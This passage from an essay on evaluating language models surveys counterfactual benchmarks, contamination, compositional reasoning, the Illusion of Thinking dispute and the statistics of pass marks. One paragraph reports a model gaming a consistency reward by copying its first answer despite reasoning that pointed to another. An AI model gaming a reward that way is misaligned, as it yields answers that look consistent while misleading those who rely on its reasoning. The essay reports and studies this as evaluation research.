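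The researchers made similar changes to ten other tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to predict the output of programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. It was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for ordinary Python. In another, GPT-4 had to say whether a chess opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%, although it answered every control question about the starting positions correctly.

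The model did much better on logic puzzles with false premises, where accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 82.7%. Wu and colleagues point out that these puzzles may allow a shortcut. If a puzzle about dogs becomes a puzzle about headphones, a model could replace "headphones" with "dogs" and solve the familiar version. Converting a base 9 sum to base 10 and back is also a translation, but it requires knowing how both bases work. A tester should choose a new rule that a model can't undo by swapping words.

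### Fresh questions: GSM1k

Much of the debate about memorization concerns GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical problem, James writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year. By 2024 the best models were getting over 95% of the test problems right, but the problems had been online for three years.

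Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, which they called GSM1k. A fair comparison requires equally difficult questions, and they took unusual care over this:

- They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.
- A second group of people solved each problem without seeing the answer. The researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed, which left 1,419 of the original 2,108.
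- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% they would get by guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.
- Two models trained only on data from before 2021, which could not have included either set, did about equally well on both.

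The largest drop on the new problems was 8%. Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets.

Even the models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They find it more plausible that Mistral Large had also seen the old problems but could solve new ones just as well.

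### New names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. In each template they replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and added conditions to make sure that the answers still made sense (for instance, that a number of people is whole). They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 variants, and tested 25 models. In a further experiment, they added a detail to each problem that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Some of the results were:

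| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |

Changing the names in a problem reduced the models' accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer by adding conditions, such as a discount on large phone bills, and accuracy fell further. They hypothesized that current models imitated reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

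Other researchers questioned whether the drops in the second column were real. The score on the original problems is uncertain because there are only 100 of them. If Gemma 2 27B could solve 88.3% of problems like these, it would still get 92 or more out of 100 by chance about one time in six, assuming its successes on different problems were independent. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, which uses *GSM-Symbolic* as a case study, argues for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant by that standard, but say that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main argument.

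That test doesn't account for the variants coming from the same 100 problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, allowed each template to have its own difficulty and ran 20 of the models again. The change in accuracy was significant for only eight. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original problems, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers similar. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

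Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompt formats on the eight models, two in plain language and two that asked for a short program. For five of the models, the drop was no longer significant with any of these formats, so the original prompt format may partly explain the drop.

A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect small effects reliably. *GSM-Symbolic* also reports that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. This would be very unlikely by chance if the results were independent, but every model was tested on the same 100 originals, and if those have easier numbers, all the models should do better on them. *GSM-Symbolic* is reasonable evidence that some small models of 2024 relied on familiar problems, but weak evidence that language models do so in general, especially since GPT-4o's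 score barely changed.

### Irrelevant details and newer models

The drops in the last column of the table are too large to be due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. When asked what Liam should pay for school supplies now, given that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices.

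These are mistakes, but other questions in the set are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. According to the answer key, the donation is irrelevant. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison. A person might do the same, assuming the donation was mentioned for a reason.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test of how much such ambiguity matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 similar ones for the new test. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 together reproduced the large drops in accuracy found in 2024. Another model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed the added details and judged them truly irrelevant in only 117 questions. On those questions, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, and none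 of the drops was distinguishable from zero. A second, more lenient reviewer kept 36% of the questions, and the result was the same.

This is good evidence that badly posed questions caused much of the drop, but probably not all of it. The reviewers were also language models, and they may have called a detail ambiguous for the same reason that other models mishandled it. One rejected question mentioned that "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each". Most careful readers would ignore this when working out this season's weight. Asking people to solve the questions would be a better way to choose which ones to keep.

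Leading models can therefore handle altered school mathematics when the questions are clear, so such tests no longer distinguish between them. New rules remain harder. The models in the 2026 physics study described in the previous section had trouble applying altered laws that they had correctly identified. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce the solutions to some programming benchmark problems, which is a reason to prefer new or altered problems.

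### A change and its reversal: double counterfactual consistency

Someone has to work out new answers to altered (what-if) questions before they can be used to score a model, as in two 2024 papers. *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, by González and Nori, measures a model's counterfactual consistency by the share of what-if questions it gets wrong, which should stay below some limit. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, by Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, proposes scores that balance accuracy on ordinary questions and what-if questions.

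Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, avoid this by having the model change a question and then undo the change. They call their measure *double counterfactual consistency*. The model goes through three steps:

1. It answers the original question.
2. It makes up a change to the question (an intervention) and answers the changed version.
3. It makes up a second change that cancels the first, and answers again.

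The third question should be the same as the first, so the answers should match. If Ŷ(0) is the model's first answer and Ŷ′(0) its third, the score for a question is

DCC = 1 if Ŷ(0) = Ŷ′(0), and 0 otherwise.

The model's overall score is the average across questions. No answer key is needed.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. The model Phi-4 correctly answered that 25 are OLED. It then changed the problem by adding a promotion that sold five more smart TVs out of the same total, which left 20 OLED ones. Finally, it removed the promotion and got 25 again, so it passed.

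Phi-4 failed on a question about Sophie, who has 62 toys: 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and an unknown number of balls. It correctly answered that there are 14 balls. It then changed the total to 70 and got 22, also correctly. But when it changed the total back to 62, it also reduced the stuffed animals to 6, and so got 16. Its arithmetic was right each time, but it made a mistake in undoing the change. Keeping everything else fixed when one thing changes is an important part of answering what-if questions.

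#### What the score leaves out

The second answer doesn't count towards the score, although it is the only one that answers a what-if question. Lin and colleagues say a correct third answer depends on a correct second one. But in the television example, Phi-4 worked out the third answer from the original fractions and never used the 20. It would have passed even if it had said the promotion left 7 OLED televisions.

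A model can also pass with wrong answers. For a 1 m pendulum with a 4 kg bob, the believer expects a period of 1.0 seconds (the correct answer is 2.0). If the tester swaps in a 1 kg bob and then swaps the 4 kg one back, the believer will say 1.0 seconds again and pass. Lin and colleagues consider this an advantage because it separates a model's accuracy from its ability to follow changes. That is reasonable as long as nobody takes the score to show that the model's beliefs about the subject are correct.

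They measured six openly available models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. On GSM8K, most models were more accurate than consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorization. Making up a change and then undoing it may also give a model extra chances to make mistakes. On CruxEval, a test of reasoning about short Python functions, consistency was generally higher than accuracy, so many consistent answers must have been wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy and consistency were both low.

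#### Using the score to improve answers

Lin and colleagues used the score in two ways. For selection, they had a model repeat the three steps until its first and third answers matched, which took 3.97 attempts on average. For training, they rewarded the model whenever the two answers matched.

The researchers tested both methods on GSM8K problems altered by adding either an irrelevant detail or an extra condition, such as counting Randolph's age as 0 unless he is at least 63 years older than Sydney. Both methods improved accuracy substantially over asking the model once, with or without solved examples in the prompt, and training helped slightly more than selection. The Qwen models were an exception on irrelevant details. The solved examples seemed to disrupt their usual way of reasoning, and selection worked well for them without the examples.

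The methods helped less elsewhere. On altered CruxEval programs, the Llama models improved but the others got worse. On the original GSM8K problems, the methods did little or no better than solved examples alone.

Selection gave each model about four attempts, while the models in the comparison had only one. Sampling several answers and choosing the most common one is a well-known way to improve accuracy, but Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with it. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from changing and restoring the question.

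Training can also teach a model to copy its first answer, since that is the easiest way to earn the reward. Llama 3.2 3B did this on the question about Randolph after longer training than usual. It first answered 55, wrongly treating 55 as at least 63. In the third step, its reasoning pointed to a different answer, but it wrote 55 again. Lin and colleagues recommend stopping the training early, or asking the three questions separately so that the model can't see its first answer. A tester who uses the score only to evaluate a model should also ask the questions separately.

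### What the training data can add

Altered questions show memorization only indirectly. A more direct approach is to check whether the training data contained the test questions, a problem researchers call *contamination*. Developers often search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in a benchmark and remove them. This misses reworded copies, and outsiders usually can't do it because companies rarely publish their training data.

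Outsiders can sometimes measure the probability a model assigns to the exact text of a question, which tends to be higher for text the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM8K and found that models that assigned higher probability to the old problems tended to have larger drops on the new ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This supports the idea that some models had partly memorized GSM8K, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model might also assign high probability to the text because it was trained on many similar problems.

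Other research compares a model's successes with what is common in its training data. According to *GSM-Symbolic*, Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that models did better on arithmetic with numbers that occur more often in the data. Dziri and colleagues (2023) broke calculations into steps and found that the training data was more likely to contain the same sequences of steps when a model was right. Both results show that familiarity helps, but not whether the model remembered an answer or had more practice with the method.

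Researchers can distinguish these by estimating how much each training document affected a particular answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) did this for two models, using a sample of their training data. The most influential documents often stated the answer to factual questions, but usually not to simple mathematical problems. For those problems, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type, and they often showed how to solve them with a formula or a program.

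We would expect this if the models had learned a method for the mathematical problems. The method could still be narrow and work only with the usual rules, and altered questions can show how far it extends. Tracing shows where an answer probably came from, but the researchers examined only part of the training data, so documents stating the answers may have existed elsewhere in it.

### Remembering and understanding together

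Someone who understands pendulums may remember that a 1 m pendulum has a period of 2.0 seconds and still be able to work it out. Wu and colleagues likewise describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum. They found that GPT-4 tended to do better under altered rules on the kinds of problem where it did better under the usual rules, which suggests that some of its skill carried over.

A small drop doesn't rule out memorization. Suppose a model can work out a share *w* of the questions and has memorized the answers to a share *m* of the old ones, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. It gets an old question right if it can do either, so its accuracy is *w* + *m*(1 − *w*) on old questions and *w* on fresh ones, a drop of *m*(1 − *w*).

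| Can work out | Has memorized | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on fresh questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 50% | 12% | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The second model roughly resembles Phi-2 on GSM1k. The third has memorized every answer and still has a smaller drop, because it can work out most of the answers without recall. A tester who wants to know what a model can work out should therefore give more weight to its accuracy on fresh questions than to the size of the drop.

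Recall causes errors when a model gives a remembered answer even though the question has changed, as when it answers a sum in base 9 with 89, the base-10 answer. An ordinary slip would rarely produce the answer to the original question, so a tester can look for recall by counting how often a model's wrong answer to an altered question would have been right before the change.

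## Asking for new combinations of things the model knows

A tester can also write a new question without changing any facts, by combining things the model already knows. The crammer in the pendulum example could only guess the period of a 4 m pendulum on the Moon, because no answer in the book combined that length with that gravity. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts *compositional generalization*. Such questions are about the real world, so a wrong answer can't come from misreading a strange rule, as it could with sums in base 9.

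### Why recombination suggests understanding

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the *generality constraint*, which holds that someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F, for any other property G and thing b they have an idea of. For example, a person who can think that the clock is slow and that the pendulum is heavy should be able to think that the clock is heavy. If they couldn't, we would suspect that they had memorized two sentences and had no separate idea of heaviness. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to this strong version and defends a weaker one. A tester needs only the modest claim that understanding comes with the ability to combine ideas in a reasonable range of ways.

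Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), used a similar observation to argue about how minds work. They noted that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this *systematicity*. We would expect it if people build thoughts from separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, because both thoughts use the same parts. Connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's language models, consist of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that such a network could just as easily learn to represent one of the two thoughts without the other. As *Systematicity redux* explains, this left connectionists with a dilemma. A network that isn't systematic is a poor theory of the mind, but one that is systematic because it runs a symbol system is not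 an alternative to symbols.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that if the argument worked, no network could represent structured thoughts, yet everyone agrees that networks can run symbol-processing programs. He traced the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example, a network with one unit for each concept. That network can't distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John", because both activate the same three units. But a concept can also be represented by a pattern spread over many units, and the pattern for John can vary with his role in the sentence. Chalmers trained a network to turn the patterns for active sentences directly into patterns for passive ones, without first breaking them into words. It also succeeded on sentences outside its training set.

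Chalmers showed that networks can be systematic, so systematic behavior doesn't require symbolic parts. But whether a particular network is systematic depends on its training. If a person tells us that John loves Mary, we can assume they could also understand "Mary loves John", but a tester has to check whether a model can.

### Building the test

Suppose the combined question is "What is the period of a 1 m pendulum on Mars?" The answer is about 3.3 seconds. Working it out takes two parts: gravity on Mars is 3.7 m/s², and a 1 m pendulum under that gravity has a period of 3.3 seconds. The tester writes many questions with this structure and then takes four steps:

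1. Ask about each part separately, to confirm that the model has mastered it.
2. Choose combinations whose answers the model is unlikely to have met in training.
3. Ask the combined questions, in separate conversations from the parts.
4. Compare the score with what the scores on the parts predict.

Suppose the model gets each part right 90% of the time. If errors on the two parts are independent and the model never fails to join them, it should get 81% of the combined questions right (0.9 × 0.9). If it gets only 50% right, the likely problem is joining the parts, which the model seems to do correctly about 62% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.81).

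The errors may not be independent, but this hardly matters here. The model knows both parts of 90% of the questions if its errors always fall on the same questions, and 80% if they never do. The prediction therefore lies between 0.8 and 0.9, well above 0.5. A tester can also avoid assuming independence by counting only the combined questions for which the model got both parts right.

A score well above the prediction is also suspicious, because the model may have used a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by Yang, Kassner and colleagues gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" just because that country and Johansson often appear in the same texts. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point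 and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) separates three reasons a combination can be hard: the number of steps, switches between skills, and the need for a result from much earlier in the problem. Changing one at a time shows which causes trouble.

### Early results

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of about 21,000 simple commands such as "walk left twice", each paired with a sequence of actions. When they tested networks on commands held out of training at random, the best network got 99.8% right. They then trained networks on commands that used other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but used "jump" only by itself. On new combinations with "jump", such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right. The random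 test hadn't revealed this problem because the training commands had included every word in many combinations.

Lake and Baroni largely solved this in 2023 by changing the training. They trained a network on many small invented languages, each with different word meanings, so it had to infer the meanings from a few examples each time. In one test, 25 people and the network learned nonsense words for colored circles and for operations such as repeating a circle three times. People got 81% of the new combinations right and the network about 82%. The network also made almost no mistakes on the "jump" commands. Although it could recombine words, it failed completely on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than those in its training.

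Ofir Press and colleagues (2022) asked language models roughly 8,600 questions that each combined two facts, such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" Many texts mention her birthplace and many list calling codes, but few would put the two together. The researchers defined the *compositionality gap* as how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it gets both parts right. The gap stayed at about 40% across GPT-3 models of different sizes. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining them. The gap narrowed when the researchers prompted the models to write out and answer the intermediate questions.

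#### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that models can fail to use even a single fact in both directions. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed it, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. The researchers called this the *reversal curse*, and it also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

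The curse affects facts that a model learned in training. If the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, models can easily reverse it. This suggests that they grasp what "composed" means but cannot retrieve the fact when the question runs in the opposite direction. People have a milder version of the same difficulty, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards. A reversal failure is therefore better evidence of a gap in recall than of a failure to understand the relation. A tester can check which it is by asking the question again with the fact in the prompt.

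### Joining facts without writing anything down

Later researchers asked whether models could combine facts without writing out any steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that the models couldn't get the combined answer from memory or through a shortcut. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. They did well on the same kind of question when they could write out the steps.

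How well models combine real facts varies greatly with the kind of fact. The best models in the study by Yang and colleagues could combine about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

Newer models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested whether models could answer, without written reasoning, questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). To limit the effect of guessing, he chose questions where always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 34%, and on four-step questions no model did much better than chance. The Gemini figures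 are somewhat uncertain because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's written reasoning directly. He counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it in the response.

In one of his experiments, Greenblatt asked models to add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 86%. He then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such facts. Naming an element from its number is easy for these models, so their scores should have barely changed, but they fell to 36% and 7%. The models had the facts and could add them, but often couldn't use the sum for another step without writing it down.

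Two changes to the prompt helped. Before answering, the models in the main experiment read an irrelevant string of numbers from 1 to 300. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60%, perhaps because it gave the model room for more computation. Greenblatt also put tables with all the necessary facts in the prompt. With the tables and the question repeated, Opus 4.5 got every two-step and three-step question right. Like the reversal curse, the difficulty mostly arises when a model has to recall facts instead of reading them in the prompt.

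Smaller models can struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters after general training on text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and listed other people born in the same year as each of them. The model then had to give the birth year of one of the others. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the best models were right only about half the time. Adding a few paragraphs of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

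### Joining steps in writing

A reasoning model can write down an intermediate result and read it back. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much this helps on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked for the sum of the numbers for certain words. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in one response. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at least 80% of the time when adding up to 120 numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same accuracy with up to 432 numbers, and GPT-5 with up to 2,176.

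Training also affects how well models recombine what they know. Reasoning models usually learn first from worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, in which they try problems and are rewarded for right answers. Kong, Liu and Chen (2026) argue in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that the worked solutions supply the skills and reinforcement learning separates them so that the model can use them in new combinations. They found that models generalized better after training on solutions that combined several skills than after training on each skill alone.

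### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Nouha Dziri and colleagues, whose *Faith and Fate* (2023) linked models' successes to step sequences in the training data, also tested models on longer problems. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but almost never multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly. After GPT-3 was trained on a huge number of solved problems, it did nearly perfectly on new problems of the same size but badly on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match familiar pieces of calculations instead of learning a general method. In some of these tests, the models answered without writing out steps, and the study predates reasoning models.

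In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning models. They used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to near zero. Close to that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

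The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalize beyond a certain complexity. Critics made three main objections.

*Some of the puzzles were impossible.* In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that with a boat for three the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures in the original study. They have since removed them, but note that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

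*The models may have run out of space.* At about ten tokens (pieces of text) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a solution with about 12 disks. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before this, but argues that they stopped on purpose, since some wrote that they were leaving out the rest to avoid a long answer. This can't explain most of the failures, because with 8 disks the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, when the answer was still short.

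*Writing out moves may not test reasoning.* Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They are right that producing a well-known program is weak evidence of understanding, but failing their own test is also weak evidence of a lack of understanding, because someone can understand the method and still make a mistake while writing out hundreds of moves.

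Gary Marcus, a psychologist who regards the study as a serious blow to language models, notes in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that Lawsen's comment began as a joke and contained mathematical errors. That is a reason to check the comment's arguments, but its point about impossible puzzles is correct.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to settle the matter by repeating two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still began to fail at about 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from 4 disks. They made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without making progress toward the solution.

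On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three, so length alone doesn't explain its failures. The long puzzle is easy because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. The short puzzles have no such pattern and few safe moves.

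### What a failure on a long problem shows

People who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make mistakes if they had to write out 1,023 moves. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished what someone knows from the memory and attention they can bring to a task when discussing why people can't follow very long sentences. Their evidence was that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper, none of which changes what they know. Marcus's *A knockout blow for LLMs?* accepts that people often fail for lack of memory but says this doesn't excuse the failures of models, which have gigabytes of it. However, a model with the whole puzzle in memory may still fail to find the right detail at the right moment.

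Small error rates can also ruin long answers. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right, with independent errors, would complete the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time and the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results. A rate high enough to cause a mistake by about move 40 would also have spoiled around half of the 31-move solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of those right, so its errors were more common in larger puzzles.

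Sinha and colleagues found one possible reason. As their adding task went on, models became less accurate at each step, partly because earlier mistakes in the conversation made new ones more likely. Reasoning models did not show this effect, so it can't explain their failures in the Apple study.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose another. At each step a model has to pick out a few relevant items from everything written so far, and it does this slightly inaccurately. The inaccuracies add up, and the model outputs a wrong item once their total crosses a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is

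a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures how noisy the model's attention is. The table compares this with a constant error rate, choosing r = 0.0001 so that the two agree at length 100.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Accumulating inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

In the last column, accuracy stays near 100% and then falls steeply. The model does the same thing at every length, but on a graph the fall looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models from 2025. It fitted most of the results well, including those for a version of the Tower of Hanoi that supplied the method and relabeled the disks at random to rule out memorized solutions.

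A good fit doesn't prove the explanation is right, since other causes could produce a similar curve. Raju and Netrapalli provide better evidence with an experiment that resembles giving the model pencil and paper. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each digit in a multiplication with its place, which makes the relevant digits easier to find. Flash then did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. A model that lacked a method for multiplying would have gained little from the labels.

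One of their results does raise doubts about understanding. On ordinary addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers, and the formula didn't fit. When the researchers told the model exactly which method to use, the formula did fit. They suspect it had been using different methods for different lengths. Someone who understands why column addition works has no reason to do this, so an erratic pattern is more worrying than a steady decline.

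A tester can find out whether length is the problem by breaking a failed task into single steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Its system supplied the strategy, asked for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. It completed just over a million moves without a mistake. In *LEAD* (2026), the model has to give both its move and the resulting position, so a tester can distinguish a badly chosen move from a failure to keep track of the disks.

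Such a result shows that a model can carry out a plan reliably, but not that it could have found the plan or explained why it works. To check whether it could, the tester should withhold the strategy and start the puzzle partway through. A model that then makes legal moves but goes in circles, as the two copies of Gemini did, knows the rules but not how each move contributes to the solution.

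## How many questions a verdict needs

A tester who has chosen good questions still has to decide how many to ask and how many mistakes to allow. Nobody can ask every possible question about pendulums, so any verdict is based on a sample. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) worked out what a tester can conclude from a sample. Their paper, *Understanding Understanding*, has the same title as the essay about programming students.

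### A pass mark and a limit on ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding relative to a scope, in which each question has some probability of being asked. Each answer earns between 0 and 1 point, and an answer that earns 0 counts as *ridiculous*. "I don't know" would score badly as an answer to "What is 1 + 1?" but well as an answer to a question that nobody has settled.

A model understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

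- Its average score is at least the pass mark, PG. In symbols, E[S(q, a)] ≥ PG.
- The probability that it gives a ridiculous answer is no higher than a limit, RID. In symbols, P(S(q, a) = 0) ≤ RID.

Here q is a question drawn at random from the scope, a is the model's answer and S is the score. The paper's examples are a pass mark of 0.7 and a limit below 0.001.

The second condition matches how people judge each other. A bookkeeper who gets a few sums slightly wrong may understand arithmetic, but one who occasionally adds two prices and gets a negative total probably doesn't. One way to set the limit is to choose how many questions the model should be able to answer without giving a ridiculous answer. For a 95% chance of no ridiculous answer in 100 questions, (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ must be at least 0.95, so RID can be at most about 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

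The verdict can depend on the tester's choice of questions and scoring rule. Suppose one pendulum question in ten asks what changing the mass of the bob does. The believer, who thinks heavier bobs swing faster, gets these wrong and the rest right, and so scores 0.9, above a pass mark of 0.7. The believer fails only if the scoring rule treats the answers about mass as ridiculous and not merely wrong. A tester should therefore write the scoring rule before seeing any answers, and give zero to mistakes that someone who understood the subject would almost never make.

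### What a sample can establish

The tester draws n questions independently from the scope and records the model's average score, ŝ, and its share of ridiculous answers, r̂. The true values across the whole scope could be higher or lower than these. The tester also chooses δ, the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, such as 5%.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham then calculate the lowest and highest true values that fit the sample reasonably well. L(x, n, δ) and U(x, n, δ) are the smallest and largest y for which

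d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, where d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The function d measures how surprising an observed value x would be if the true value were y. There are three possible verdicts:

1. The model understands the scope if L(ŝ, n, δ) ≥ PG and U(r̂, n, δ) ≤ RID.
2. It does not understand the scope if U(ŝ, n, δ/2) < PG or L(r̂, n, δ/2) > RID. The tester uses δ/2 here because a model can fail in two ways, and each adds to the chance of failing it wrongly.
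3. Otherwise, the tester needs more questions.

The table gives their results for δ = 5%.

| Questions | A score of 0.9 supports a pass mark up to | A score of 0.9 fails any pass mark above | No ridiculous answers still allows a rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.999 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.962 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.924 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.03% |

The last column is easy to check. If a model gave ridiculous answers 0.3% of the time, it would get through 1,000 questions without one about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a model gives no ridiculous answers to n questions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that a model meets the limit of one in 2,000 therefore takes about 6,000 questions with no ridiculous answers. The simpler Hoeffding bound, which ignores how close the rate is to zero, would require millions.

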